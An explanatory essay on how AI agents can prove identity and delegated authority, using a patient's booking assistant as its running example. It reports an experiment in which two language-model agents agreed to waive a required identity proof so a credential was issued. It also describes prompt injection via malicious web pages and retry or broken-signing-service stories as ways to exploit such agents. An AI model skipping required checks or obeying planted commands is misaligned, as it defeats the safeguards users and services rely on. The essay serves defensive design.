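Attestation could fill one of these gaps by showing what software is running. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what is inside. When Fernhill loads its assistant there, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software. The clinic's server sends a random number, and the processor signs the number and the fingerprint with a key that only the chip holds. The server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with the one published for Fernhill Assistant 4.2. The random number prevents Fernhill from reusing an answer recorded before it changed the software.

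The clinic has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a thief who extracts the key from one chip can forge attestations. A matching fingerprint is useful only if somebody has examined the software it identifies. If the sealed area contains only the program that fills in forms, while the language model runs in another data centre, the fingerprint doesn't cover the model. An attested assistant can also still follow instructions on a malicious web page, because the page arrives after the processor has taken the fingerprint.

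Even if the clinic knew exactly which model was running, it still wouldn't know what the model would do. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that people can formally verify a simple rule-based bot against its specification. Current proof systems can't do this for a language model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. Attestation therefore suits the narrower purpose of letting the clinic confirm that a message came from the same version of an assistant that a tester examined.

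### When two agents meet

Web Bot Auth identifies the visitor to a website. If the clinic had its own booking agent, Pratt's assistant would also need to verify that the agent belonged to the clinic before giving it her date of birth. Both agents might lack a web domain of their own.

One way for an agent to prove which service sent it is to use a decentralised identifier (DID). The agent's software creates the DID from its own public key, so no authority has to issue it (*Who is the 'I' in AI?*, 2026). Anyone can use the DID to look up a short document containing the current public key. Many systems keep these documents on a distributed ledger, a database that several organisations maintain and no single one can secretly alter. The agent proves that the DID is its own by signing with the matching private key.

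Anyone can create a decentralized identifier (DID), so having one is no evidence that an agent is trustworthy. That evidence comes from credentials that third parties issue to the DID's holder, in a standard format called verifiable credentials. The agent stores its credentials and shows only the ones it needs. The other agent checks the holder's signature on the presentation and the issuer's signature on the credential. It can do this without contacting the issuer, so the issuer needn't learn which agents the holder has dealt with.

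The issuer can investigate before it signs. In *AgentDID* (2026), a proposed system of this kind, the issuer tests whether an agent runs the language model it claims to run and can use the tools it lists. But this test can't by itself rule out that the agent will switch to a different model a week later.

### An experiment with agents that check each other

*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system of this kind in which language models ran the checks. It had two organisations, each with one agent that issued credentials and another that started with a basic credential stating only that it was an agent there. To get a fuller credential, the second agent and the issuer first had to verify each other. The second agent could then use the fuller credential to prove itself to an agent from the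 other organisation.

Ordinary software made and checked the signatures, because a language model can't do the calculations reliably. The models controlled everything else, following instructions in plain English. Each model decided what to send, when to call the checking software and when the procedure was complete. The researchers used OpenAI models from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4.1. With each model, they ran the procedure inside each organisation 100 times and the procedure between organisations 10 times. They report using five models but name only four, so the total was either 1,050 runs or 840.

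Success depended heavily on the model and the software around it. GPT-4.1 completed nearly every run in one organisation but had a low success rate in the other, which used almost the same instructions but a different programming framework. Some agents forgot data they had already received, and others kept waiting for a message that never came. Models also dropped or misspelled fields when passing credentials on, so the credentials failed the signature check. The procedures were also slow, almost entirely because of the models. Looking up identifiers and running the checks took less than 1% of the time.

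Nearly all these failures were safe, because an agent that should have received a credential didn't get one. In a single run, one agent failed to prove its identity, and the two agents agreed that the other's proof was enough. The issuer then issued the credential, although the instructions required both agents to prove their identities.

Only one such case occurred in at least 840 runs, but nobody in the experiment was trying to cheat. An attacker could repeat the conversation thousands of times, or send a plausible story about a broken signing service, and would need to succeed only once. The models tested are now old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues also caution that their results depend on their set-up and don't show that models can never run such procedures. Even so, they plan to have fixed code handle credentials. The model would still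 start conversations, decide which credentials to share and interpret claims written in ordinary language.

That division makes sense for the clinic too. A few lines of ordinary code can refuse any booking whose signature fails, whatever the message contains. The code should run before the clinic's agent reads the request and should give the agent only the result. The agent can then judge whether a sore knee needs a longer appointment, but it should not be able to overlook a missing signature.

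## How can an agent show whom it acts for without exposing them?

Fernhill's signature lets the clinic confirm which service sent the booking, but not whether Joan Pratt asked for it. Pratt can let her assistant act for her in two ways. She can give it the password to her patient account so that it logs in as her, which security engineers call impersonation. Or she can use delegation, giving it a credential that identifies her and the assistant and states which acts she permits and when her permission ends.

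If Pratt gives the assistant her password, it can do everything she can, including read her test results, and she can stop it only by changing the password. A delegated credential can limit it to booking appointments, and she can cancel that credential without affecting anything else. The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. Its white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) recommends credentials that name both the user and the agent, so that records show who gave permission and who acted.

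Many agents still impersonate their users, including, according to the OpenID white paper, those that work through a browser. Pratt may have no alternative, because delegation works only if the clinic's website accepts delegated credentials. In its reply to NIST's consultation, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a mismatch between what people expect of agent identity and what developers have built.

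### One permission, from grant to withdrawal

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to add agents to OpenID Connect and OAuth 2.0 using three tokens, which are short signed files. An ID token describes the user, an agent-ID token describes the agent, and a delegation token links the two and limits what the agent may do.

Suppose Pratt signs in to the clinic's website through her email company, which acts as her login provider. The booking could then go as follows.

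1. Pratt signs in to the login provider, which issues her ID token.
2. She registers her assistant there, or Fernhill does so in the background when she sets the assistant up. The agent-ID token names Fernhill, the version and the session.
3. She tells the assistant to book something for her knee. Her phone shows the permission it needs and, when she approves, signs the delegation token.
4. The assistant sends all three tokens to the clinic with its request.
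5. The clinic's software checks the signatures, compares the request with the permitted acts and the expiry time, and asks the login provider whether Pratt has withdrawn her permission.
6. If everything is in order, the clinic books the slot and records that Fernhill's assistant made the booking for Pratt.

The delegation token might contain these entries:

```
principal:     patient 4471
agent:         fernhill-4.2:7c19e0
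valid at:      clinic.example
may:           book one physiotherapy appointment
               move that appointment once
may not:       read or change medical records
user token:    sha-256:Jd82...
agent token:   sha-256:m0Pe...
expires:       Thursday, 09:00
withdrawal:    https://login.example/status/83c1
signature:     Qz5f... (Pratt's key)
```

The two lines that begin "sha-256" are fingerprints of the other tokens, and they prevent anyone from attaching Pratt's permission to a different agent. A thief who copied all three tokens could still present them, so the clinic should also require Fernhill's signature on the request. If Pratt withdraws her permission on Wednesday, the next check at the withdrawal address fails and the clinic refuses further changes, but the appointment stays in the calendar until somebody cancels it.

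South and colleagues have the user sign the delegation token so that nobody can forge a permission. Few people have their own signing key, so Pratt's phone would presumably have to store one, and she would need a way to recover it if she lost the phone.

A valid token, like a valid signature, doesn't rule out planted commands, which might make the assistant choose the wrong day. But these commands can cause at most one booking and one change, because the clinic's ordinary software rejects any other request, even if the attacker has completely fooled the language model.

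Delegation of this kind is easiest inside one organisation. In *Who's asking*, the payments company Block describes an internal system in which each request identifies the user, the software acting for them and the limits of its authority. The white paper and *AI Identity* both find the serious gaps at the boundary between organisations. Pratt's assistant crosses such a boundary when it contacts the clinic.

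### Setting the limits

Pratt would probably say "get my knee seen to, but keep my old records out of it", but the clinic's software needs a list of what is allowed. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as booking an appointment, from limits on resources, such as the medical records. Ordinary software can reliably enforce resource limits by comparing each request with the list. Task limits are harder to write down because nobody can foresee every step in getting a knee seen to.

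The paper proposes that a language model translate the user's sentence into formal rules and show them to her for approval, and that ordinary software then enforce them. It doesn't establish how reliably models translate, which matters because Pratt may well approve a faulty list without reading it.

Asking her to approve every step would be worse. The white paper gives a hypothetical example of an agent that manages an advertising budget and turns one instruction into hundreds of changes within seconds. A person who had to approve each change would soon approve them all without reading them. It is more practical to set limits in advance and ask only about unusual requests. An OpenID standard called CIBA lets an agent send these questions to the user's phone and continue other work while it waits for an answer. For instance, if the only available slot costs £180, the assistant could ask Pratt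 before taking it.

Stating an agent's limits also helps the relying party. South and colleagues describe a doctor's agent that logs in to a medical portal with credentials that don't mention its limits. The portal gives it a patient's whole record, including a video it can't process. The agent diagnoses the patient from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end. If the credentials had stated that the agent could read only text, the portal could have asked a person to watch the video.

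OAuth also assumes that a program acts for one person, but some agents work for a group. In an example from the white paper, a finance chief's agent answers questions in a group chat and reveals salaries that only the chief may see. There is no standard way to limit such an agent to what everyone in the chat may know. A household assistant that announced Pratt's appointments to her whole family would have the same fault.

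### When one agent passes the task to another

Suppose Pratt gives her assistant, agent A, a broader permission. A hands the booking to a scheduling agent, B, and B hires a third agent, C, to contact clinics. The clinic then receives a request from C, which is unknown to both Pratt and Fernhill.

An agent should be able to pass on only the authority it has, and preferably less. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, the rule requires that *P*(C) ⊆ *P*(B) ⊆ *P*(A) and *t*(C) ≤ *t*(B) ≤ *t*(A), where *P* is the set of acts an agent may perform and *t* is the time its permission ends. Engineers call this scope attenuation.

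| From | To | Permitted acts | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pratt | A, her assistant | Read her calendar, book and move physiotherapy appointments, pay up to £40 | Friday, 17:00 |
| A | B, a scheduling agent | Book and move physiotherapy appointments | Thursday, 09:00 |
| B | C, an agent that contacts clinics | Book one appointment at this clinic | Tuesday, 12:00 |

If C asks to move an appointment, the clinic refuses, even though A could have moved it. If B claims to have given C access to Pratt's calendar, that grant has no effect because B never had access.

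The white paper describes two ways to enforce the rule. With the first, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an agent asks a central server for a narrower token each time it hands work on. The server can then enforce one policy and cancel tokens easily, but every handover has to wait for the server, and whoever runs it can see who is working for whom.

The alternative is a token that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. Macaroons, one such format, rely on a calculation called HMAC, which combines a secret key with a text to give a string that nobody can produce without the key. Suppose the clinic issues the original token and keeps the key *k*. The strings are then:

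- *s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, token number)
- *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "only physiotherapy appointments")
- *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "one booking, before Tuesday at 12:00")

A receives *s*₀, adds the first restriction, and gives B the text and *s*₁. B adds the other restriction and gives C the text and *s*₂. C can't remove B's restriction, because that would require *s*₁, and nobody can work backwards from *s*₂ to *s*₁. The clinic starts from *k*, repeats the calculations and checks that it arrives at *s*₂.

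A macaroon proves that authority was narrowed, but not who narrowed it. For the clinic to trace the request back to Pratt, each agent must also sign a statement that names the next one. Without those signatures, nobody can tell after five false bookings whether B or C was at fault. But the clinic also learns from them which contractors Fernhill uses, and the contractors may learn that they are working for a woman with a sore knee. B could use a number instead of her name, and C needs her name only if it writes the message.

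Withdrawing permission is harder still. If Pratt changes her mind at 11:00, Fernhill can stop A at once, but C's token needs no central check and works until noon. The white paper calls this problem largely unsolved. It points to the Shared Signals Framework, a protocol for sending security notices between companies in near real time, which helps only if every company in the chain has installed it. It also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a token. Because C is limited to one booking, a late withdrawal can leave Pratt with at most one unwanted appointment.

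Short expiry times also limit the damage, but they don't suit long tasks. If Pratt asks her assistant to watch for a cancelled slot over the next three weeks, a one-hour token would expire too soon, while a three-week token would give a thief up to three weeks to use it. Fernhill could renew short tokens automatically while her permission stands, and have the assistant ask for her approval through CIBA when a slot appears.

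### Acting for a company

The clinic might also hear from an agent that claims to represent Pratt's health insurer and asks for her treatment history. The clinic would need to know that the insurer exists and that someone there with the authority to do so sent the agent. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a worldwide system of codes, called LEIs, that identify companies and other legal entities. Its verifiable LEI, or vLEI, is a signed version that software can check.

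The vLEI system is a chain of credentials. Under GLEIF's *Qualified vLEI Issuer Identifier Governance Framework and vLEI Credential Framework* (2026), GLEIF gives credentials to qualified issuers, which vouch for legal entities, and further credentials cover people's roles in each entity. The clinic's software could therefore check that a recognised issuer vouched for the insurer and that a certain claims manager works there. According to GLEIF's *Expanding vLEI Ecosystem* (2025), the check also shows immediately whether a credential has been revoked. The chain depends on the issuers staying in business and in good standing, and the 2026 rules add a grace period to give companies time to contract with a new issuer.

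The link from the claims manager to the agent is still under development. GLEIF argues that an agent should carry proof of the organisation's legal identity, the agent's delegated authority and the limits on it. A June 2026 proposal, *draft-hood-agtp-lei*, describes how to record a chain from the legal entity through its human officers to the agent. Agent-Anchor, which GLEIF describes as a prototype, ties an organisation's credential to an agent so that others can check it during a call. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in payments* (2026) explores how vLEIs could support payments by agents. The organisational credentials are in use, but their use for agents is still mostly a plan, which GLEIF has an interest in promoting.

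A company loses little privacy by proving its name, which is usually public. Its employees may lose more, since role credentials identify them. The system can't help Pratt, who is not the kind of legal entity that LEIs cover.

### Permission to pay

Payments need stricter proof, because a customer can later deny having approved a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records approval in signed files called mandates. If the clinic wanted a £25 deposit, for example, a mandate would record the customer's approval of it.

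1. Pratt tells her assistant to book physiotherapy this week and pay a deposit of up to £40. The Intent Mandate records this instruction with her signature.
2. The assistant finds a slot on Thursday with a £25 deposit.
3. Pratt approves that slot and price, and her approval signs a Cart Mandate. If she has authorised the assistant in advance, it can produce the Cart Mandate itself, provided that the purchase meets every condition of the Intent Mandate.
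4. The clinic keeps the mandates as evidence in case of a dispute.

*Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes a protocol for checking authority, explains that AP2 ties the mandate to a fingerprint of the transaction's contents. If someone changes £25 to £35, the fingerprint no longer matches, even though £35 is within Pratt's limit. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is instead meant to let merchants authenticate the agent.

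Spending limits can fail when agents work in parallel. Suppose Pratt allows £60 in total, and two agents each find a £40 purchase at the same moment. Each checks that £40 is below £60, and together they spend £80. The protocol in *Provable Authority* avoids this by reserving money before anyone pays. The first request reserves £40, leaving £20, so the second fails. After reserving the money, the protocol issues a credential that works for only one transaction. The paper also cites work by Lan and colleagues that adds single-use checks to AP2, to stop anyone from reusing a mandate while several transactions are running.

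The detail that makes mandates good evidence can also reveal a lot. A signed instruction to "find someone for my knee before the tribunal hearing" would settle a dispute over the deposit, but the clinic does not need to know about the hearing. An Intent Mandate should contain the limits on the purchase and leave out the conversation that led to them.

### Many users behind one service

The clinic needs to know who its patient is, but most websites that the assistant visits don't need to know who is using it. Each site sees only Fernhill, so it needs a way to block one abusive user without blocking the rest.

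Sites have been able to ask visitors to switch off a proxy or VPN that hides them. Rijo reports that, according to Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), this will stop working when most traffic comes from agents. Cloudflare wants sites to be able to recognise users who come through an agent and hold them responsible, as if they had visited directly. It announced a coalition to take the idea to standards bodies, but didn't name the members.

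Cloudflare's Hashed User ID already gives sites a partial solution. When someone logs in to a site that uses the feature, Cloudflare converts the login name into a fixed string. Lee explains in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* that a login name always produces the same string on one domain but a different string on any other, and that Cloudflare doesn't log or store the name. The site can see, for example, that one account has logged in from three countries in a day, and block that account without blocking Fernhill's other users.

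The feature works only where people log in, so it wouldn't help with the clinic's public booking form. It also identifies the account rather than the person or agent using it. If Pratt has given her assistant her password, the ID is the same whether she, the assistant or a thief logs in. An abuser can open another account, although Lee argues that creating credible new accounts takes far more effort than changing network addresses.

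Under a proposal called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a visitor to a website would not need an account, but would present a token showing that somebody has already vouched for them. According to TechSpot (2026), the site would not learn who the visitor is, which other sites they have used or who vouched for them. Mozilla's *PACT* (2026) explains that websites now show block pages and endless puzzles to people who use private windows or VPNs, because these people look like bots. Cloudflare announced the proposal in June 2026 with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, and plans to submit it for standardisation.

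Such tokens depend on a way to sign something without seeing it. The cryptographer David Chaum began work on anonymous credentials in the 1980s (*Anonymous credentials*, 2026), and his blind signature is the simplest version. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, but in a small example, the issuer publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret.

1. Pratt's software picks 9 as its token and 2 as a random disguise. It multiplies 9 by 2³ to get 72, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 6, to the issuer.
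2. The issuer signs by raising 6 to its secret power, 7, and dividing by 33. It returns the remainder, 30.
3. Pratt's software removes the disguise by dividing 30 by 2, which gives 15. This is the signature.
4. A website raises 15 to the power of 3 and divides by 33. The remainder is 9, so the signature matches the token.

The issuer has seen only 6 and 30, and the website sees only 9 and 15. Even if they share these numbers, they can't connect the two pairs, because a different disguise would have turned any other token into the same 6.

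Anonymity makes it harder, but not impossible, to stop an abuser. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens* describes a related design in which each token carries credits. A visitor gives up the token with each request and gets a new one for the remaining credits. If the visitor misbehaves, the issuer withholds the new token. Only one request at a time can use a token, so an abuser can't run many copies of an agent on it at once. Schlesinger reports that Cloudflare and Google were exploring the design to limit AI agents.

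An abuser who loses one token can look for another. *PACT* (2026), a critical blog post, predicts "token farming", in which people collect tokens in bulk for abusers to use. It warns that the obvious remedy, proof from secure hardware that the visitor's device is genuine, would revive Web Environment Integrity, a Google proposal that was abandoned after fierce opposition. Both predictions are plausible, but no system has been deployed on which to test them.

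Personhood credentials would make it much harder to replace a blocked pseudonym. An issuer checks that someone is a real person and gives them one credential, which contains a secret *s*. For each site, the person's software calculates a pseudonym, *p* = F(*s*, site), and proves that it comes from a valid credential without revealing *s*. The same site always gets the same pseudonym, so a person it blocks can't simply obtain a new one. Sites also can't match the person's pseudonyms with each other.

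South and colleagues suggest combining these credentials with delegation, so that a forum for humans could admit an agent acting for a verified person. Their example is Australia's social media ban for children, under which age checks may also shut out agents that act for adults. However, a person could lend or sell a credential to a spammer, and someone blocked by mistake would find it hard to regain access. People who lack the documents an issuer requires might get no credential.

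| Scheme | Who learns what | Who could link visits | What a site can do about one abuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed User ID | The site knows the account already. Cloudflare handles the login name but says it doesn't keep it. | The site can link visits by one account. Two sites can't match the IDs, but could compare email addresses. | Block the account |
| PACT | The issuer learns that the visitor passed its test. The site learns that someone vouched for the visitor. | Neither site nor issuer, from the token alone | Refuse the request and, if tokens carry credits, withhold the new token |
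| Personhood credential | The issuer learns who the person is. The site learns that one real person stands behind the visit. | Each site can link visits to itself. Sites and issuer together can't link them by the pseudonyms. | Block the pseudonym for good |

The table leaves out Fernhill because none of these schemes hides Pratt from the company. Fernhill runs her assistant, so it knows her account, every site the assistant visits and what she asked for. An agent on her own computer would avoid this, but then she would have no large service to vouch for her.

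### The privacy objection

People can still read most websites without saying who they are. Pratt can look up knee operations, compare clinics and change her mind without any clinic knowing it was her. If every agent had to prove whom it acts for, this reading would leave a record under her name. That record would reveal more than an ordinary browsing history, because a delegation token can include what she wants done. Someone looking for a refuge from a violent partner, or a lawyer to sue their employer, has more to lose than Pratt.

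The records could also all end up with the login provider. When the clinic asks the provider whether Pratt's permission still stands, the provider learns that she is seeing a physiotherapist, and it would learn about her bank, her solicitor and her union in the same way. The white paper accepts that the traceability auditors need also makes it possible to track people across sites and build detailed profiles of their behaviour. *Anonymous credentials*, which is mainly about age checks, warns that a poor design could produce a "citizen-level transcript" of everything a person does online. It adds that websites funded by advertising would have a strong reason to keep proven identities, since these become more valuable as bots multiply.

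Even a carefully designed system may come to demand more identifying information over time. PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* quotes Cloudflare's own warning that once systems for checking anonymous proofs exist, "what gets proven can expand." A site that now accepts a token from any issuer might later require one that depends on having a Google account, and then one that depends on having a passport. Pratt could refuse in theory, but not in practice if every clinic in town required the same thing.

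Designers can use a different pseudonym for each site so that websites can't combine their records through a shared identifier. South and colleagues would also give an assistant separate credentials for work and home. These measures protect Pratt while her assistant is only reading, but they stop working when she gives two sites the same name, email address or card number, as she must for most bookings and purchases.

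With selective disclosure, the assistant could prove that a patient of the clinic had authorised it to ask about waiting times, without showing which patient. Verifiable credentials allow this and need no central login provider. South and colleagues note, however, that OpenID Connect has better-tested tools for cancelling and renewing tokens, and they expect mixed systems to be the practical choice. The white paper describes fitting such techniques into existing standards and regulations as a significant challenge. Selective disclosure also cannot protect Pratt if a site requires all of Pratt's information.

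For that reason, the most important safeguard is to ask for identification only when the stakes are high. Much of what sites want to know doesn't require a name. Cloudflare lists questions such as whether a visit is part of an attack and whether a crawler takes more than it gives back. A site can answer these from the visitor's behaviour. Pratt's assistant could read opening hours with no token, or with an anonymous one if the site is under heavy load. It would give her name only when booking the appointment.

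Each site decides for itself what counts as high stakes, and when it asks for too much, the visitor bears the harm. A clinic that demands full identification for a flu jab avoids a few missed appointments and gains a list of names. Technical standards can make it possible for sites to ask for less, but getting them to do so would take a law, or a browser or agent service large enough to refuse excessive requests on its users' behalf.

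## Who keeps the registries of agents, and who could be shut out?

The clinic can now check which service sent the booking and whether Pratt allowed it. It still doesn't know whether Fernhill reported its key stolen an hour ago, whether other clinics have complained about version 4.2, or which company owns the domain fernhill.example. A registry can hold this information. It links agents' identifiers to facts about them, such as their owners, keys, certifications and incidents, and its keeper can mark an entry as no longer valid.

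Marking an entry in this way is called revocation. Without it, sites that rely on signed web requests may keep accepting a stolen key for a day. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, propose a registry that would show a revocation to everyone within five minutes. The clinic benefits only if it looks up Fernhill at each booking. It then depends on the registry being online, and the registry's keeper can see which agents the clinic looks up.

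The power to remove stolen keys from a registry also lets its keeper remove operators it dislikes. So for any registry, it matters who can be refused an entry, who can remove one, and whether someone who runs their own agent on a laptop can register at all.

### Identity records and disclosure records

An identity registry records which key and owner belong to an agent's name, and whether the entry is still valid. A disclosure registry records what people say about the agent. The operator might declare which model it uses, an auditor might certify its security, and a clinic might report that it made a double booking. These statements deserve different amounts of trust, because operators want to look good, an audit covers only the version the auditor saw, and a complaint may come from a competitor.

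Courtney and colleagues keep the two kinds of record separate. Their registry establishes only who the agent is. The agent's operator can list auditors' certificates in a separate file, and independent scoring companies would track disputes and payments. An earlier version of the design, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), gave the registry more to judge, including whether an agent's claimed abilities and its practices complied with the registry's policies and the law. The newer design seems safer because it gives the registry's keeper fewer grounds for refusing anyone.

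Few disclosure records would help the clinic today. The 2025 AI Agent Index collects what developers have disclosed, but only about widely used agents, so a small operator like Fernhill would not appear in it. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collect reports of harm from all kinds of AI systems, but mostly from the news, which rarely covers a lost physiotherapy slot, and neither is organised by agents' identifiers. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, but an appointment assistant would probably not count as one. If Fernhill's identity record lists two double bookings by version 4.2, the clinic most likely has only Fernhill's word that there were no others.

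### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties each agent to a domain name. Its main author works for GoDaddy, which sells domain names and so has a financial interest in the idea. Fernhill would register its assistant as follows.

1. Fernhill sends a request to a registration authority. The request contains a domain, a version number, a public key and at least one web address where others can reach the agent.
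2. The authority asks Fernhill to put a random string on the domain, which only someone who controls the domain can do.
3. The authority issues a certificate for the name `ans://v4.2.0.assistant.fernhill.example`, which includes the version.
4. It records the registration in a public log to which it can add entries but from which it can remove nothing.
5. Fernhill adds a pointer to the log entry to its domain's public records.

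Any change to the assistant's software or settings requires a new version number and a new registration. The clinic might then find this history, in which the last entry is for its own booking agent:

```
1   3 March   registered  v4.1.0.assistant.fernhill.example
2   9 June    registered  v4.2.0.assistant.fernhill.example
3  20 June    revoked     v4.1.0.assistant.fernhill.example
4   2 July    registered  v1.0.0.desk.clinic.example
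```

The log relies on a hash function, *H*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Its operator calculates a fingerprint for each event and then combines the fingerprints in pairs:

- *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the fingerprints of events 1 to 4
- *left* = *H*(*a*, *b*)
- *right* = *H*(*c*, *d*)
- *root* = *H*(*left*, *right*)

The operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that the log contains event 3, it sends the clinic *d* and *left*. The clinic calculates *c* from the event itself, combines it with *d* to get *right*, combines that with *left*, and compares the result with the published root. If anyone has altered event 3, the two won't match. In a log of a billion events, the proof needs about 30 fingerprints, less than a kilobyte in total. A similar proof shows that today's log is last week's log with entries added and none removed.

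One company may run both the registration authority and the log. Courtney and colleagues accept that it could then forge events with no independent check. To limit the damage, they would also publish each root on a ledger the company doesn't control, so that it couldn't backdate an entry or quietly rewrite old ones.

#### What the log can and can't expose

Courtney and colleagues give the example of a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model. Under ANS, the supplier would have to register the change, and anyone could then see that the audit covered an earlier version. But this depends on the supplier reporting the change. Independent monitors compare an agent's domain records and published description with the log, and should notice a changed domain record within 24 hours, but they don't examine the model. If the supplier changes only the model, its records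 and description still match the log. Attestation from secure hardware might catch this, but Courtney and colleagues leave it to future work.

The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced in June that it intended to launch ANS, and said that users could verify whether an agent's "code and operational history remain authentic and unchanged". The April draft supports a weaker claim, that users can verify which version an operator declared and when.

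ANS also gives only partial protection against look-alikes. In another of the draft's examples, a company's payment agent must decide whether to wire $50,000 to an agent that may be impersonating a supplier's agent. A fraudster who owns a convincing domain can pass the domain check as easily as the real supplier. Including an LEI, the code that identifies a legal entity, in the registration is optional.

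#### Getting in and being removed

The basic test for entry is whether the applicant controls the domain, which leaves little room for favouritism. Courtney and colleagues have not yet settled the fees or how to allocate names and handle disputes.

An operator can revoke its own entry. The authority must revoke an entry when it finds that the domain has changed hands, and it also revokes an entry when the domain repeatedly fails the ownership check. It suppresses an entry, which removes the agent from search services, after several reports from more than one monitor that the agent's records don't match the log. The reports must include evidence the authority can check. Suppression can be reversed, unlike revocation, and neither deletes anything from the log.

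To register, Pratt's nephew would need to buy a domain and have an address where others can reach his agent, which a laptop at home usually lacks. The log would keep a public record of every version he registered, under a domain that might contain his surname. He could instead let a hosting platform register the agent for him, but he would then depend on the platform.

A domain seller can suspend the nephew's domain, and a registration authority can revoke his ANS entry. An executive of the network company Infoblox therefore overstates the case in the Linux Foundation's announcement by saying that ANS has "no gatekeeper". ANS's designers plan to let many authorities operate side by side, but software would then need a list of the ones that comply with the rules, and somebody would have to decide which authorities are on it.

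Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes the published ANS specifications as drafts, but ANS now has a steering committee and software that developers can try. GoDaddy already runs a registry based on ANS, in which operators can publish their own entries.

### Registries run by companies

Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, compared five ways of listing agents and their tools. One of them, the MCP Registry, lists tools that agents can connect to through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard. To publish there, a developer must log in with an account on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site. A developer who wants a name based on a domain must also prove control of that domain. Anyone can read the entries.

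The MCP Registry stores descriptions of tools and leaves security checks to the sites that host the software, so an entry is not evidence that a tool is safe. A developer who loses a GitHub account also loses the ability to publish, even if the reason had nothing to do with the tool. Other services can keep their own copies of the registry, so an entry that disappears from the original may survive elsewhere. This helps a developer whose entry the registry removed by mistake, but it also keeps dangerous tools in circulation.

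Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is a directory for use within a business. The clinic could list its own booking agent there, set conditions on what the agent may reach, and remove it when a contract ends. An employer can reasonably have this much control over its own systems. But such a directory does little for Pratt's assistant, which does not belong to anyone on the clinic's staff.

Cloudflare already does much of a registry's work for visitors from outside. Operators have to register their key directories with it, and it can refuse or remove their verified status. The nephew could in principle register too, but his key might identify him.

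A directory can also run without a central keeper. In the AGNTCY Agent Directory Service, another of the five systems, many organisations run connected computers that store and find entries. Each entry's name is a fingerprint of its contents, so anyone can detect an alteration, whichever computer supplied the entry. Singh and colleagues suggest that blockchain records, for instance through a system called ERC-8004, could further reduce the directory's reliance on a central authority. No single organisation could then easily erase an agent's entry, whether the agent was the nephew's or a fraudster's. An organisation can still choose which other computers it exchanges entries with.

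### State schemes

#### Estonia

Estonia has the most detailed public plan. On 17 June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal for "AI ID codes", according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). The codes are meant to let an agent act for a person, company or organisation with limited powers, such as viewing data but not changing it, or preparing payments only up to a certain amount.

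Estonia narrowed its plan over the summer and autumn. In October, Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reported that companies would not be able to register agents at first, and that each individual could register only one. Economy minister Liina Vahtras said the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, but would not give agents their own identities.

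Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism. It called the draft incomplete and contradictory, and warned that it could be dangerous if adopted as written. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said a code alone doesn't make an agent secure. The agent must also be able to prove its identity and sign documents as securely as a person with a national ID card. Otherwise, people might give broad powers to something easier to break into than their own accounts. No ministry approved the draft by the deadline.

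The cabinet approved a bill anyway on 12 November. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reported that it would amend the Public Information Act to let people register an agent code. Supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt, according to the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости (*Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*, 2026). The bill is not yet law. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a related state project to prepare rules for how public services should check an agent's authority and trace its actions.

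The design could suit a self-hosted agent better than ANS does. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), a personal account of the discussions, describes a code that belongs to a person and that any of their software could use. It would resemble the personal code that every Estonian resident has, but would probably begin with a 9 and sit in a separate register. The personal code isn't secret, and knowing it doesn't let anyone log in as its owner. Estonians already use these codes to give each other limited powers. For example, an accountant can file a company's taxes under her own name, and the tax and customs board alone offers more than 191 separate permissions.

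If Pratt and her nephew lived in Estonia, he could replace the software on his laptop every week and keep the same code. The clinic would learn that a machine was acting for a particular person, but nothing about the machine itself. The limit of one agent per person would matter little if a code covers all of a person's software, as Ilves describes. If a code covers only one agent, someone with separate assistants for work and home would have to choose between them. At first, companies could not register agents, and neither could people abroad who have no Estonian personal code.

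#### China

China has announced its first national standard on connections between AI agents. Biometric Update's *'Age of agentics' prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, citing the South China Morning Post, describes it as a plan for a "closed-loop system" that would manage all AI agents' identities under one framework. The standard has seven parts and would let businesses connect their agents through standard components.

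A standard like this could just be a shared technical format, or it could become a condition for going online. Biometric Update doesn't report whether compliance will be compulsory, who would issue the identities or how anyone could lose one. Those details would determine whether a person in China could still run their own agent without permission.

#### The United States

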